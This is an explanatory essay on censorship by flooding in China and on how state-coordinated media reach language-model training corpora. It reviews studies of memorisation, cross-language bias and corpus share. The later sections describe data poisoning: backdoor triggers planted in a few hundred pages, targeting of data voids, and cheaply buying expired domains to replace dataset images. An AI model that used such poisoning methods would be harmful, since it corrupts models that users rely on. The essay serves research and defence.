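# Flooding and the cost of shaping what AI models learn

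## Censorship by volume, and how web text becomes training data

Flooding means controlling information by publishing large amounts of competing material instead of removing what is unwelcome. Governments have long aimed it at human readers, and the best-studied case is China. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from a corpus of text that developers gather from the web. A government that floods the web may also flood the corpus, whether or not it was thinking about language models.

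### Fear, friction and flooding

The term "flooding" comes from the political scientist Margaret Roberts. Her doctoral thesis, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014), sorted censorship by how it affects people looking for information. Fear deters people who know that a topic is off limits and what may happen to them if they raise it. Friction makes information harder to reach, for instance by slowing a website, deleting posts or pushing a search result far down the page. Flooding makes other information easier to reach. A government writes up its preferred story and puts it where people will come across it without looking, but does neither for the stories it dislikes.

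Roberts uses party slogans as her example of flooding. "Harmonious society", which China's then leader Hu Jintao introduced in 2005, spread through posters, schools and newspapers until it was hard to avoid. Roberts found about 71,000 mentions of it on the blogs of a single Chinese portal. Ordinary people were repeating obvious propaganda, and this spread it to places where the government published nothing. Measuring flooding by counting pages on government websites would miss these repetitions.

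Friction can look too weak to matter. In 2010 the Chinese government began throttling Google's services after the company stopped filtering its search results. A patient user could still get through. Google's share of the Chinese search market nonetheless fell from almost a quarter that year to 3 percent in 2013, and many of the young people Roberts interviewed had no idea that the slowness was deliberate. (Some observers thought that Google was already losing to Baidu, its Chinese rival, so throttling may not explain the whole fall.)

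Roberts's later book, *Censored* (2018), generalizes from such cases. It argues that Chinese censorship works as a tax on information, and that a government may prefer a tax to a ban. Many observers had concluded that the censorship did not work, because a reader with a virtual private network, software that routes traffic around the state's blocks, can get to most of what the government hides. But in a 2015 survey of urban residents, only 5 percent had ever got around the blocks. The rest mostly said that they did not know how or had no reason to bother, and few mentioned fear. Fear also tends to backfire. When Roberts compared pairs of similar users who had written similar posts, those whose posts the censors removed were more likely to keep writing about the topic.

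A ban also has drawbacks for the government. As Roberts told Chen (2020), in *Molly Roberts on Censored*, a state that trades with the world cannot seal itself off cheaply, and a central government needs to hear about local corruption and grievances. The tax fails when people want something badly enough to put up with it, as they do in a crisis or when the state blocks their entertainment. Downloads of circumvention software, for example, jumped when China blocked Instagram. Flooding is useful to a censor at those moments because it gives anxious people something to read without revealing that anything is missing.

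### The 448 million posts

The best-known flooding operation is the fifty-cent party, people who write social media posts for the Chinese government while posing as ordinary citizens. The name comes from a rumoured fee of 50 cents (about eight US cents) per post. Journalists, most scholars and other internet users agreed that these people spent their time arguing with the government's critics, but nobody had a verified set of their posts.

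*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) draws on leaked email. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of email from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. Commentators had been sending the office copies of their posts to claim credit for them, and the researchers extracted 43,757 posts from the emails. More than 200 government agencies accounted for 99.3 percent of the posts. The writers were officials with other jobs, and the archive contained no evidence that anyone was paid 50 cents a post.

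The researchers sorted the posts into five kinds: taunts at foreign countries, arguments over contested issues, uncontroversial praise or suggestions, factual reporting, and cheerleading, which includes patriotism, inspirational quotations and gratitude to revolutionary martyrs. They found no taunts or arguments in a random sample of 200 leaked posts, and estimated that cheerleading made up about 80 percent of the full set.

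King and colleagues then looked for similar accounts elsewhere, since the one district might be unusual or its officials might have reported only their blandest work. They selected accounts that had commented on or forwarded a county government's posts and had ten followers or fewer, regardless of what the posts said. Across a random sample of 100 counties, cheerleading made up 64 percent of what these accounts posted, while taunts and argument made up about 4 percent each. The researchers then privately asked the people behind the accounts, in flattering terms, whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official phrase for this work. Of those who replied, 59 percent said yes, compared with 57 percent of commentators known from the leak and 19 percent of users who were presumably ordinary. Only 6.5 percent answered, but the match between suspected and known commentators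 is hard to explain if the selection criteria were picking out the wrong people.

The posts came in bursts. One day in July 2013, the Zhanggong office circulated an email about riots in Xinjiang and reported within hours that it had produced hundreds of posts on topics such as local economic development and the "China Dream", President Xi Jinping's slogan. King and colleagues infer that the purpose is to change the subject whenever people might gather in the street, but they concede that they could not measure how much the posts distract anyone.

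Their estimate of the operation's size, 448 million posts a year, is much rougher. They started with the 30,215 leaked posts from one year and multiplied by about five, because only 202 of the 1,031 dedicated accounts they had found in the district appeared in the leak. That gave 154,216 posts, or 0.53 per internet user in Zhanggong. They applied this rate to Jiangxi province to get 10.65 million posts, then applied Jiangxi's rate to all of China's 618 million users. At each step they assumed that one place resembles another, and they gave no margin of error. The calculation is also inconsistent. The provincial step implies about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi, but the national step divides by 14.68 million, which raises the rate to 0.73. Keeping the rate at 0.53 would give about 328 million posts, which is the same order of magnitude.

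These posts are a tiny share of what people in China write online. King and colleagues estimate that 212 million of them appeared on commercial sites, among roughly 80 billion others, or about one in 380. (Their paper gives one in 178, but that is the ratio for all 448 million posts.) If this kind of flooding works on people, it probably works through timing. Timing should matter much less in a training corpus, where a post from the night of a riot sits alongside text from every other year. The text's information about the subject matters more there, and a post thanking the martyrs contains no information about Xinjiang.

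### Scripted news

In *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*, Waight, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured how much news the Chinese government writes itself. They call an article scripted propaganda when the government supplies the text and newspapers must reprint it with little or no change.

SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, a research brief from a Stanford centre on China's economy, describes how researchers looked for scripted articles in 46 newspapers. They searched 11 million articles published between 2012 and 2022 for clusters of near-identical articles that at least ten papers had run on the same day. Clusters that large suggest coordination, because articles that papers share for ordinary reasons, such as weather reports and football results, rarely form them. The researchers then checked the clusters against more than 1,000 leaked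 propaganda directives.

On 90 percent of days, the vast majority of Communist Party newspapers carried at least one script. Scripts grew from 6.7 percent of front-page articles in party papers in 2012 to 20.3 percent in 2021, and papers increasingly copied them word for word. Across the whole paper, the share grew more slowly, from 6.1 to 7.8 percent. The share rises sharply on politically sensitive days, but published figures for the peak differ. It is 30 percent of articles in major newspapers according to Waight and colleagues' abstract, and over 50 percent in party papers according to the Stanford brief. Commercial papers also print scripts, but at a lower rate. On Sina.com, a popular news portal, scripts made up about a tenth of headline stories.

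For anyone worried about language models, scripted articles are more troubling than the cheerleading, because they are finished prose under a real newspaper's name and cluster on subjects where the government has a position to defend. SCCEI reports that 40.6 percent of articles on diplomacy were scripted. "State-coordinated media" is a useful term for the wider category of news that a government scripts or curates, whoever publishes it. The category includes news on Sina.com, which a list of state-owned outlets would leave out.

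### From web page to model

Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, warned that censorship and propaganda could influence AI developed in democracies through the data. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, gives an example of friction and flooding working together. China blocks Wikipedia, whose Chinese edition has 1.3 million entries, while Baidu Baike, a government-backed alternative, has over 27 million. When Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, asked Roberts whether bots had made human commentators obsolete, she said the commentators' posts would still matter because they "will feed the training data that will produce the next model".

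Web text passes through several stages before it reaches a model, and each can weaken the effect of flooding. Suppose Xinhua, China's state news agency, issues a report on a border dispute and a dozen newspapers put it on their websites the same morning.

**Crawling.** A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages. Publishers can tell crawlers to stay away, and their choices alone can change the mix of sources in a corpus. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large public corpora that draw on Common Crawl, for pages from state-owned and state-funded outlets, including the BBC and Russia's RT. In English, outlets under government editorial control supplied 39 percent of those pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. These figures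 apply 2025 labels to every year; with 2022 labels, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent. Much of the rise came after mid-2024, because independent broadcasters blocked crawlers and their pages fell several-fold, not because the controlled outlets suddenly published more. The friction here came from publishers protecting their work, and it raised the share of pages from governments that give theirs away.

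**Text extraction.** A saved page is mostly code, menus and advertising. Extraction software is designed to keep the headline and article body and discard the rest. It sometimes drops article text or keeps unwanted material, but it usually preserves the text of a plainly laid-out news story.

**Removal of duplicates.** Developers remove repeated text because it wastes computing time and makes a model more likely to memorise it. The usual tools also catch near-copies, so the dozen reprints may shrink to one or two, depending on how much each newspaper altered. The number left also depends on where developers look for copies. FineWeb's developers compare pages within each crawl of the web but not between crawls, so the same article can reappear in the next crawl. Li and colleagues counted 118 million state media articles in the two corpora and estimate that removing duplicates across the whole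 collection would leave only 58 million, which means each article appears about twice on average.

**Quality filtering.** Some filters are simple rules that discard pages that are very short, repetitive or mostly symbols. Others are small models trained to pick out text that resembles good reference material. Both kinds mostly measure form. They cannot check who controls the disputed border, and an agency report in clean prose looks much like any other competent journalism.

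**Pretraining.** This is the first and largest stage of training itself. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the model so that it gets better at predicting each token from the ones before it. In symbols, training lowers the sum

loss = −Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

over the corpus. Every token adds one term, so whoever writes more of the text on a subject has more terms pulling their way. Imagine a phrase that occurs n times in the corpus, with a particular continuation following it k times. Taken on its own, the probability that makes the loss smallest is k/n. If a government writes nine of every ten articles on the border dispute, k/n for its version approaches 0.9. If somebody invents a phrase that nobody else uses, k/n can be 1 with very few documents. Real models depart from this ideal, because they generalise across similar phrasings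 and because a handful of occurrences may be too few to leave a mark. But the fraction does show how an outsider might get influence either from volume or from rarity.

**Post-training.** Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then train it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, until it follows instructions and declines some requests. They can teach it to give both sides of a territorial dispute even if the corpus favors one, or teach it a government's line directly. A company can also put controls on top of the finished model. Jennifer Pan, Roberts's co-author on the 448 million posts, told Truex that she asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about visiting a section of the Great Wall, and the whole chat vanished when the answer got to Mao Zedong. A chatbot that repeats an official line is therefore weak evidence,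 by itself, that flooding reached its corpus.

### What a model learned and what it looks up

Many chatbots also fetch web pages while they answer, a process called retrieval. The Xinhua report can affect answers this way right away, without any training, until the search system stops returning it. Text used in training takes far longer to have an effect, since somebody has to crawl it and then train a model on it, but it may then affect answers for as long as the model stays in use. It is also much harder to remove something from a trained model than to drop a bad site from a search index, which a developer can do in an afternoon.

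Li and colleagues tested the effect of retrieval alone. They asked four models 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and varied the documents that the models could consult. Retrieving state media made the English answers less accurate in 8 of 16 settings, made little difference in 6 and helped in 2. Retrieving Wikipedia helped in 7 of 8, but the comparison is biased in its favor because answers counted as accurate if they agreed with Wikipedia. More tellingly, answers to the same question differed most between languages when the model consulted only English-language material written for foreigners by the government of the country whose language the question was in. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may weigh their sources better. The experiment did not retrain the models, so it cannot show how the same articles would affect a model trained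 on them. Conversely, when a chatbot is tested with web search switched on, the result may come from the pages it retrieved rather than from its training.

### Two strategies and three views of the danger

Planted text is any text that somebody puts online, or into a corpus, in order to influence a model. It can serve two strategies.

Corpus saturation means flooding a corpus so that one side supplies much of the text on a subject. A government would be doing this if it published so many Uyghur-language articles about Xinjiang that a model had little else in Uyghur to learn from. State media's current share of web text indicates where this is conceivable. Li and colleagues found that state media supply 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2. Controlled outlets account for 58.5 percent of those, or about a tenth of all the Uyghur pages. These outlets may not all be Beijing's, because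 the list that Li and colleagues used now also counts the US-funded Radio Free Asia as controlled. In English, all state media together supplied 0.2 to 0.6 percent of pages. In Chinese, the figure was 0.2 percent, although counting by web address would miss scripts on commercial sites.

Direct poisoning means placing a small number of crafted documents in a corpus to produce a chosen behaviour. Someone might publish a few hundred pages in which an invented phrase always comes before gibberish. A model trained on them could behave normally until a prompt contained the phrase, and then produce gibberish. A planted behaviour that depends on a trigger is called a backdoor. Poisoning does not always need a trigger. It can also target a data void, a subject with so little reliable text that a few planted pages may make up most of what exists.

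Researchers disagree about which of these to worry about. Some hold that volume already shapes models without anyone having to plan it. Waight, Yang and colleagues make that case with six studies in *State media control influences large language models*. Others point to direct poisoning, arguing that a few documents can influence a model more than a propaganda ministry's whole output, for far less money. Sceptics reply that most planted text never reaches the training data, or that later training masks the effect of whatever does.

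Much of the disagreement is about whether a model's answers depend on a side's share of the training text or on the number of documents it contributes, regardless of the corpus's size. If share matters, influence becomes more expensive as developers enlarge their corpora, and small languages are the most exposed. A larger corpus offers no protection if the number of documents is what matters. There is also disagreement over how much planted text remains after filtering and post-training, what each strategy costs, and whether developers can keep such text out or governments can do anything useful about it.

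## The view that state media already shape models by volume

The best evidence that volume already matters comes from six studies that Waight and colleagues reported in *Nature* in May 2026. They argue that governments which control the news at home are influencing chatbots built abroad, because the companies that build them train on the open web. Outsiders cannot check this directly, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret and it would cost far too much to retrain a large model without state media and see what changed. The researchers instead looked for wording from state media in a public corpus, tested whether commercial models could recite it, trained a small model on it, and looked for similar effects in the commercial models. They concede that each result has other possible explanations, and base their argument on all six studies together.

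### State wording in a public corpus

The first study searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages, built from Common Crawl. The researchers compared its about 189 million Chinese documents with two collections of state-coordinated media: about 530,000 scripted articles from their earlier work on Chinese newspapers, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news.

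They broke each document into overlapping runs of five words and scored how much the runs in two documents overlapped, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). They counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. A score this low can still indicate copying, because a saved web page often contains a lot besides the article, and unrelated writers seldom share many five-word runs. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6 percent of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8 percent did.

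By this test 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of Chinese CulturaX. The rate was much higher among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, such as Xi Jinping or the National People's Congress, ranging from 3.28 to 23.98 percent depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. The political rates matter more for the argument, because a model's answer about a party congress should depend mainly on what the corpus contains about party congresses. The 3.1 million documents are those that remained after CulturaX's developers removed duplicates.

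Waight and colleagues note that this is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own web address. That comparison favors their argument because it counts state media passages copied anywhere on the web, but only counts Wikipedia pages on a single site. In a fairer comparison, they searched the whole corpus for text from about 746,000 Chinese Wikipedia articles, and state-coordinated media still matched about 12 times as many documents.

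A match shows that a page shares official wording, but not necessarily the official view. Most matched pages had only some passages in common with a state article. When the assistants judged whether the page and the article had the same main subject, they most often answered that there was no central focus, usually because the page was a jumble of unrelated items. An essay attacking a party resolution would also match if it quoted enough of the resolution. On the other hand, the two collections cover only a small part of what the Chinese state publishes. The researchers found even higher match rates when they compared a sample of CulturaX with 7.2 million articles from Xinhua and about 90,000 transcripts of the state broadcaster's evening news.

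### Why so few matches came from official sites

Only 12.2 percent of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The researchers identified these sites by checking web addresses against China's government domain and a list of 3,383 mainland news sites. The same sites supplied 7.64 percent of all Chinese documents in CulturaX, so they were more common among the matches, but not overwhelmingly.

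The rest were scattered across the web. The largest supplier was a news site owned by the Communist Party's Beijing committee, with 4,059 matched documents. The ten largest supplied less than 1 percent of the 3.1 million in total. They included a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. The paper does not explain why the manufacturer's website carried official prose.

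Some of the gap is probably measurement error, because the list of news sites must have missed some. The researchers think most of it comes from the spread of official language. The Chinese state standardises the wording of sensitive subjects, and people who write about those subjects pick up the approved phrases even when nobody has sent them a script. Roberts saw something similar when ordinary bloggers repeated "harmonious society". Foreign news outlets that quote scripted articles may spread the wording further. As a result, crawlers find much of the state's text on pages with no visible connection to the state. A developer who removed every known government and news site would still keep about seven-eighths of the matched documents.

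### What commercial models can recite

CulturaX is not the corpus behind ChatGPT or Claude, so the second study tested the commercial models directly. Models memorise a small part of their training text, and are more likely to memorise text that is repeated. The researchers used a statistical procedure to select the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most characteristic of state-coordinated media, and a similar number characteristic of the rest of Chinese CulturaX. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether it produced something very close to the other ten.

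The five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases. They did at least as well on these as on the ordinary ones. An obvious worry is that official phrases are easy to guess, because officials always finish them the same way. The researchers checked by measuring the entropy of each opening:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the fraction of times that the opening leads to the ending x. If an opening always has the same ending, H is zero and anyone who knows the language well could complete it. H was zero for 44 percent of the ordinary phrases, which included a lot of boilerplate, such as notices that a site does not endorse the articles it reposts, but for only 6.5 percent of the state phrases. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, yet the models recited them at least as often.

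But many of these phrases are slogans, such as those that invoke "Xi Jinping Thought" and then list the party's numbered doctrines. A model could learn them from the machine manufacturer as easily as from a newspaper. To find out whether models had been trained on whole scripted articles, the researchers took 6,499 articles that at least thirty newspapers had printed on the same day, chose three consecutive sentences at random from each, and gave the models the first half of each passage. They got 50 near-copies of the second half, 26 of them from Claude 3 Opus. Opus made no mistakes in one of these, a passage on training legal professionals to be loyal to the party and the country.

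Fifty is not many out of some 32,000 attempts, and several of the passages are condolence messages from Xi to foreign leaders, which follow a formula that a model could fill in without having read the original. The exact and near-exact copies are hard to explain unless the training data included some scripted articles, but they do not show how many it included or what effect those articles had.

### Training a model on scripted news

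One of *Nature*'s referees thought the influence hardly needed proving, since everyone knows that models imitate their training data. Waight and colleagues replied that the influence could easily have been lost. A model uses many of the same parameters for every language, so the English majority of its training data might have overwhelmed anything distinctive in the Chinese part. Companies also post-train their models towards values that, the researchers suspect, seldom favour authoritarian governments.

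Their third study therefore changed the training data and watched what happened. They used Llama 2 13B, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download and modify, and which had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on three different sets of Chinese text:

- scripted news articles;
- unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
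- a random sample of Chinese CulturaX, matched by length, without the documents that resembled state-coordinated media.

The researchers then gave each version the same post-training, almost all of it in English, so that it could answer questions. They asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training.

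If the extra text had made no difference, the judge would have preferred the new answer about half the time. After 6,400 examples of scripted news, it did so almost 80 percent of the time. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so the total was at most 3.3 million tokens, which is very little by the standards of pretraining. The other two sets of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. The comparison with unscripted news is the most useful because both sets came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar subjects. The difference between them therefore suggests that the government's wording has an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general.

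The models' answers help illustrate the percentages. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the model trained on 64,000 examples from CulturaX both said that it is. The model trained on unscripted news denied it and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news replied that China is a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy". But the CulturaX model also gave a glowing answer when asked whether local elections in China are fair, and wrongly described the system as multi-party.

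The effect was strongest in Chinese, but scripted news in simplified Chinese also changed answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and to a lesser extent in Korean. These languages share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese, which suggests that the effect spreads partly through shared tokens. English answers also changed, though less than Chinese ones.

The same referee had a stronger objection to this experiment. A commercial corpus mixes state media with neutral and hostile text, whereas Llama 2's extra training used almost nothing but propaganda. The researchers answered that state wording is not such a small part of a commercial corpus on sensitive subjects, and that the scripted news was not the last text used in training, because post-training came afterwards. But they accept that it came late and that models tend to retain recent text better. Llama 2 may also have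 been unusually easy to influence because it had been trained on so little other Chinese. The effect was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment with the post-training translated into Chinese, which a company selling a chatbot to Chinese speakers has good reason to include. The pattern did hold in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

The experiment makes it credible that a modest amount of scripted news can change a model's answers, but it cannot establish the size of the effect in a commercial model. Even the 80 percent figure measures only how often the answers became more favourable, so a slight change in tone would count as much as a reversal.

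### The same question in two languages

The next test, which the researchers registered in advance, compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions asked in Chinese and in English. If Chinese text mainly affects answers in Chinese, a commercial model trained on Chinese state media should give answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The researchers translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which had come from the Chinese question. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

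The researchers then repeated the comparison on a larger set of questions, using a language model as judge. It rated the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable to China in 72.6 percent of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the larger Claude 3 Opus, the figures were 68.8 and 88.2 percent. In both families, the more capable model showed the wider gap. Answers about Russia and North Korea also tended to be more favourable in Chinese. This would make sense if the models had absorbed Chinese state media's sympathy for friendly governments, but the test cannot establish its source.

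Researchers' questions can be artificial, so the fifth study used questions people had actually asked. It took 822 Chinese prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that people let researchers record in return for free access to ChatGPT. Another 130 came from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The gap between languages appeared again.

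The researchers also estimated that only about 1.7 percent of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. In a sample of those, nearly half of the users wanted the chatbot to write something for them, often a school essay or a document for work, while about 30 percent wanted information or an opinion. A slant in the model may therefore reach readers under a student's or an employee's name, even if nobody asked the chatbot for an opinion of the party.

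### Thirty-seven countries

China might be a special case, since few governments manage the news so closely. The sixth study looked at 37 other countries. In each, at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of the national language live in that country, so its media should supply much of the text in the language. The researchers asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in both the national language and English. They then compared the results with the country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

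The less free the press, the more the national-language answers tended to favour the government relative to the English ones. The six countries in the index's worst category were India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Türkiye and Vietnam. Where the press was freest, including in the Nordic countries, the Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the OpenAI models were sometimes more critical in the national language. The pattern generally held with Spanish or Chinese in place of English, and with other measures of media freedom. It mostly disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China, which is evidence against the idea that models are just more polite in some languages. It was also much weaker for questions about individual leaders, perhaps because Claude in particular was reluctant to judge politicians.

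A correlation across 37 countries could easily have other causes. Countries with little press freedom also tend to be poorer, and several of their languages have little text online. None of the paper's checks separates press freedom from wealth or from the amount of text in the language. Part of the pattern might also come from journalism in free countries rather than propaganda in unfree ones. Bad news helps competing newspapers attract readers, so Danish training text may contain more complaints about the Danish government than English text does.

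### When volume should matter most

Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution is likely to have the most influence on a model when it produces a critical mass of text on a subject, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and that few people use outside the institution's country. Consistent phrasing makes the ideas easier for a model to pick up.

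The third condition, which the researchers call language exclusivity, explains why a small government might succeed where a large one fails. Turkmenistan's newspapers have few competitors in Turkmen. British state bodies publish far more, but English text comes from all over the world, so no government can dominate it. Chinese only just meets the condition, since by the researchers' figures about 71 percent of its speakers live in mainland China, and it is far better represented online than most of the 37 languages. If the conditions are right, a determined government may be able to influence answers in a smaller language more than China influences answers in Chinese, although the paper does not measure this.

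The researchers tested the idea on vaccination schedules, which contain no propaganda. Health ministries publish these schedules, repeat them in nearly identical words and rarely have official competitors at home. The researchers collected schedules from 59 countries and asked three models, in each country's main language, how many months old a child should be for a given dose. They then looked at the 487 doses whose official timing differs from the American timing. They estimated that GPT-4o gave the country's own timing about 8 percent of the time when 60 percent of the language's speakers live in that country, and almost 17 percent of the time when 98 percent do.

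So exclusivity seems to help, but the same test showed its limits. The models most often gave the American schedule, whatever language the question was in. Even for doses on which a country departs from American advice, they gave the American answer between half and two-thirds of the time. American health agencies' advice is common in the training data, and some of its influence carries over into languages in which the agencies publish little, though they presumably did not set out to tell parents in other countries when to vaccinate.

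### Influence without intent

The vaccine result illustrates the researchers' broader claim that an institution can shape a model without meaning to. They think state influence on chatbots has so far been unintentional. The propaganda officials who wrote scripts in 2012 were writing for newspaper readers, and companies later collected the resulting text because it was free, plentiful and fluent. The researchers compare this with poisoning of training data, but point out that it can happen without anyone deliberately corrupting the data.

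That would make the influence harder to detect and, in one respect, harder to stop. Someone looking for an operation aimed at chatbots might find no plan, no budget and no unusual pages. The influence would also continue if a government promised to leave language models alone but kept managing its newspapers. Waight and colleagues warn that evidence of accidental influence gives governments a reason to seek more of it deliberately.

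Yang and Roberts, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, had already raised the underlying problem in their 2023 article, and had written in 2021 about what censorship of online encyclopedias means for language software. The *Nature* paper gives two reasons why authoritarian governments have an advantage in open web text. They can coordinate what many outlets publish, which crowds out other voices. State media also don't depend on readers' money the way commercial newspapers do, so they can leave everything free to read, while independent newspapers put up paywalls and some are suing AI companies for using their work.

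Removing text therefore changes the mix just as adding it does, and it can be very effective. Suppose a corpus contains 100 articles on a protest, 60 giving the government's version and 40 by independent reporters. The government's share is 60 percent. If 30 of the independent articles disappear, the share rises to 60 out of 70, or 86 percent, although the government has written nothing new. With all 40 independent articles still in place, it would need 240 articles to reach the same share, four times as many as it started with. The arithmetic is the same whether a censor deleted the 30 articles, a publisher put them behind a paywall or a newspaper's website blocked the crawler. Li and colleagues' finding that the number of pages from independent broadcasters fell after 2024 is an example of the last of these.

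This makes it hard to attribute everything to flooding. The *Nature* paper measures how much state text is in the corpus, but it cannot count the critical articles that were removed or that people were stopped from writing.

### Flooding readers and flooding models

Flooding works on people because they have little time. Someone who meets a page of cheerful posts may give up before reaching the critical one. In training, however, every document left in the corpus counts towards the training loss, so nobody can hide a critical article by putting other articles in front of it.

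A large volume of text can shape a model only by outweighing other text. In the previous section's idealised case, where official articles outnumber critical ones nine to one, the critical version keeps a probability of 0.1. This is weaker than hiding the critical version completely, because the model has still learned it and may produce it when a user phrases a question in a critic's terms.

Most users do not know what to ask, though, and a chatbot usually gives them one answer where a search engine would give a page of links. If a chatbot always produced the most likely continuation, a version of events that made up 60 percent of the training text on a subject could supply the answer every time. In practice, chatbots generate text with some randomness, and post-training leads many of them to describe more than one view, so the outcome is usually less lopsided. Even so, giving a single answer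 can amplify a majority view, an effect with no close equivalent when flooding targets human readers.

Readers can also see that an article comes from the *People's Daily* and make allowances. A model may learn to associate certain phrases with certain sources, but ordinary pretraining does not train it to discount those sources. The chatbot then presents what the model learned in its own even tone, without naming the newspaper. Waight and colleagues call this laundering. The scattered matches in CulturaX suggest that much of the laundering happens earlier, when official sentences appear on company websites and in other places where even a careful reader would not recognise them.

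Repetition also affects people and models differently. A person who sees the same slogan every day may stop noticing it, but a model becomes more likely to memorise a phrase the more often it recurs. Removing duplicates should reduce the effect of identical reprints, but it does much less about a phrase that recurs in thousands of otherwise different pages. Getting many people to repeat a phrase may therefore influence a model more than getting many newspapers to print the same article.

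The comparison with flooding therefore holds for the method, publishing a great deal and letting others pass it on, but not for how it works. King and colleagues thought the purpose of the fifty-cent party was distraction, which has no counterpart in training.

### Other explanations

People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, even without propaganda, and a model trained on their honest opinions would show the same gap between languages. This rival explanation is the hardest to rule out. The Llama experiment lends it some support, since even CulturaX text without detectable state wording made answers more favourable. Scripted news had a larger effect, so general sentiment is probably not the full explanation. The two causes are also hard to separate even in principle, because no sample of Chinese opinion is free of state influence. People who write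 on the Chinese web do so under censorship and after years of reading state media.

A gap between two answers also does not show which one is slanted. English-language reporting on China has its own tendencies, which might make a model unduly harsh in English. The researchers measured how favourable the answers were, not how accurate. Most political scientists could easily say which answer is more accurate on some questions, such as whether China is a democracy. On others, such as whether Deng Xiaoping did more good than harm, the more favourable answer is not necessarily less accurate.

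Companies' own choices may also contribute. If a developer does most of its post-training in English, its models could be more careful and balanced in English than in other languages. The control questions about Britain and the United States make it unlikely that a general difference in tone is the full explanation, but they would not detect the effect of post-training that dealt specifically with criticism of authoritarian governments. Again, only the companies could check this.

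Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they can identify only some of the text that the state influences directly and almost none that it influences indirectly. A more serious limit, which they also acknowledge, is that none of their experiments shows how a commercial model would behave if it had never been trained on the products of state media control. Their six studies make a good case that state text is in the training data and that it can move answers in the direction observed. But it remains unknown how much of the gap in commercial models this text accounts for, and whether the effect depends on the state's share of the text or on the number of articles.

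### Newer models

The commercial tests in the paper used models from 2023 and 2024, which companies have since replaced several times. Messing (2026), one of the paper's authors, reports that the team repeated the main tests on current models for the project's website. Across 38 countries, the less free the press was, the more favourable the answers in the national language tended to be, relative to English. The correlation was −0.89, which is very strong for data of this kind, since −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Every current model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

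The newer models also completed far more of the memorised phrases than the older ones had. This is not evidence that companies are using more state media. Larger models memorise more of everything, and Messing reports that the rates for state phrases were, as before, equal to or above those for ordinary web text. But the result rules out the hope that models would stop retaining official language simply by getting better.

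The team also ranked nine current models by how favourable they were to China, comparing their answers within a single language. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first in both English and Chinese, and its English answers used official expressions such as "whole-process people's democracy". Because DeepSeek is subject to Chinese regulation, the model's ranking may reflect its developers' deliberate choices more than what it learned from the web. The result also shows a weakness in comparing a model's answers across languages, the method half of the six studies depend on. A model that repeats the official line in every language shows little or no gap between them. If other models get better at carrying what they learn from one language into another, the gap could shrink while the influence spreads.

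## The view that a few planted documents do more than volume

Security researchers worry about an attacker who wants a model to do one odd thing when it sees a cue that nobody else uses. A propaganda ministry that wants chatbots to favor its views on thousands of questions has to outweigh everyone else who writes about them, but this attacker has no competing text to outweigh. The argument for taking direct poisoning more seriously than saturation is that such an attacker may need only a few hundred documents, and that the number barely changes as corpora grow. If so, state media's share of the web is a poor guide to how exposed a model is.

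### Reaching the data

Most early researchers on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data, and studied the damage that would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an attacker could actually do so. They studied ten image collections that developers use to train models. These collections are usually lists of web addresses with captions or labels, because storing and sharing the pictures would be expensive and legally risky. Each user downloads the pictures afresh, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can serve different pictures from the old addresses.

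The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two of the larger collections. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images, and far fewer can do damage. When the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and trained a model on it, the model mislabeled a chosen picture 60 percent of the time.

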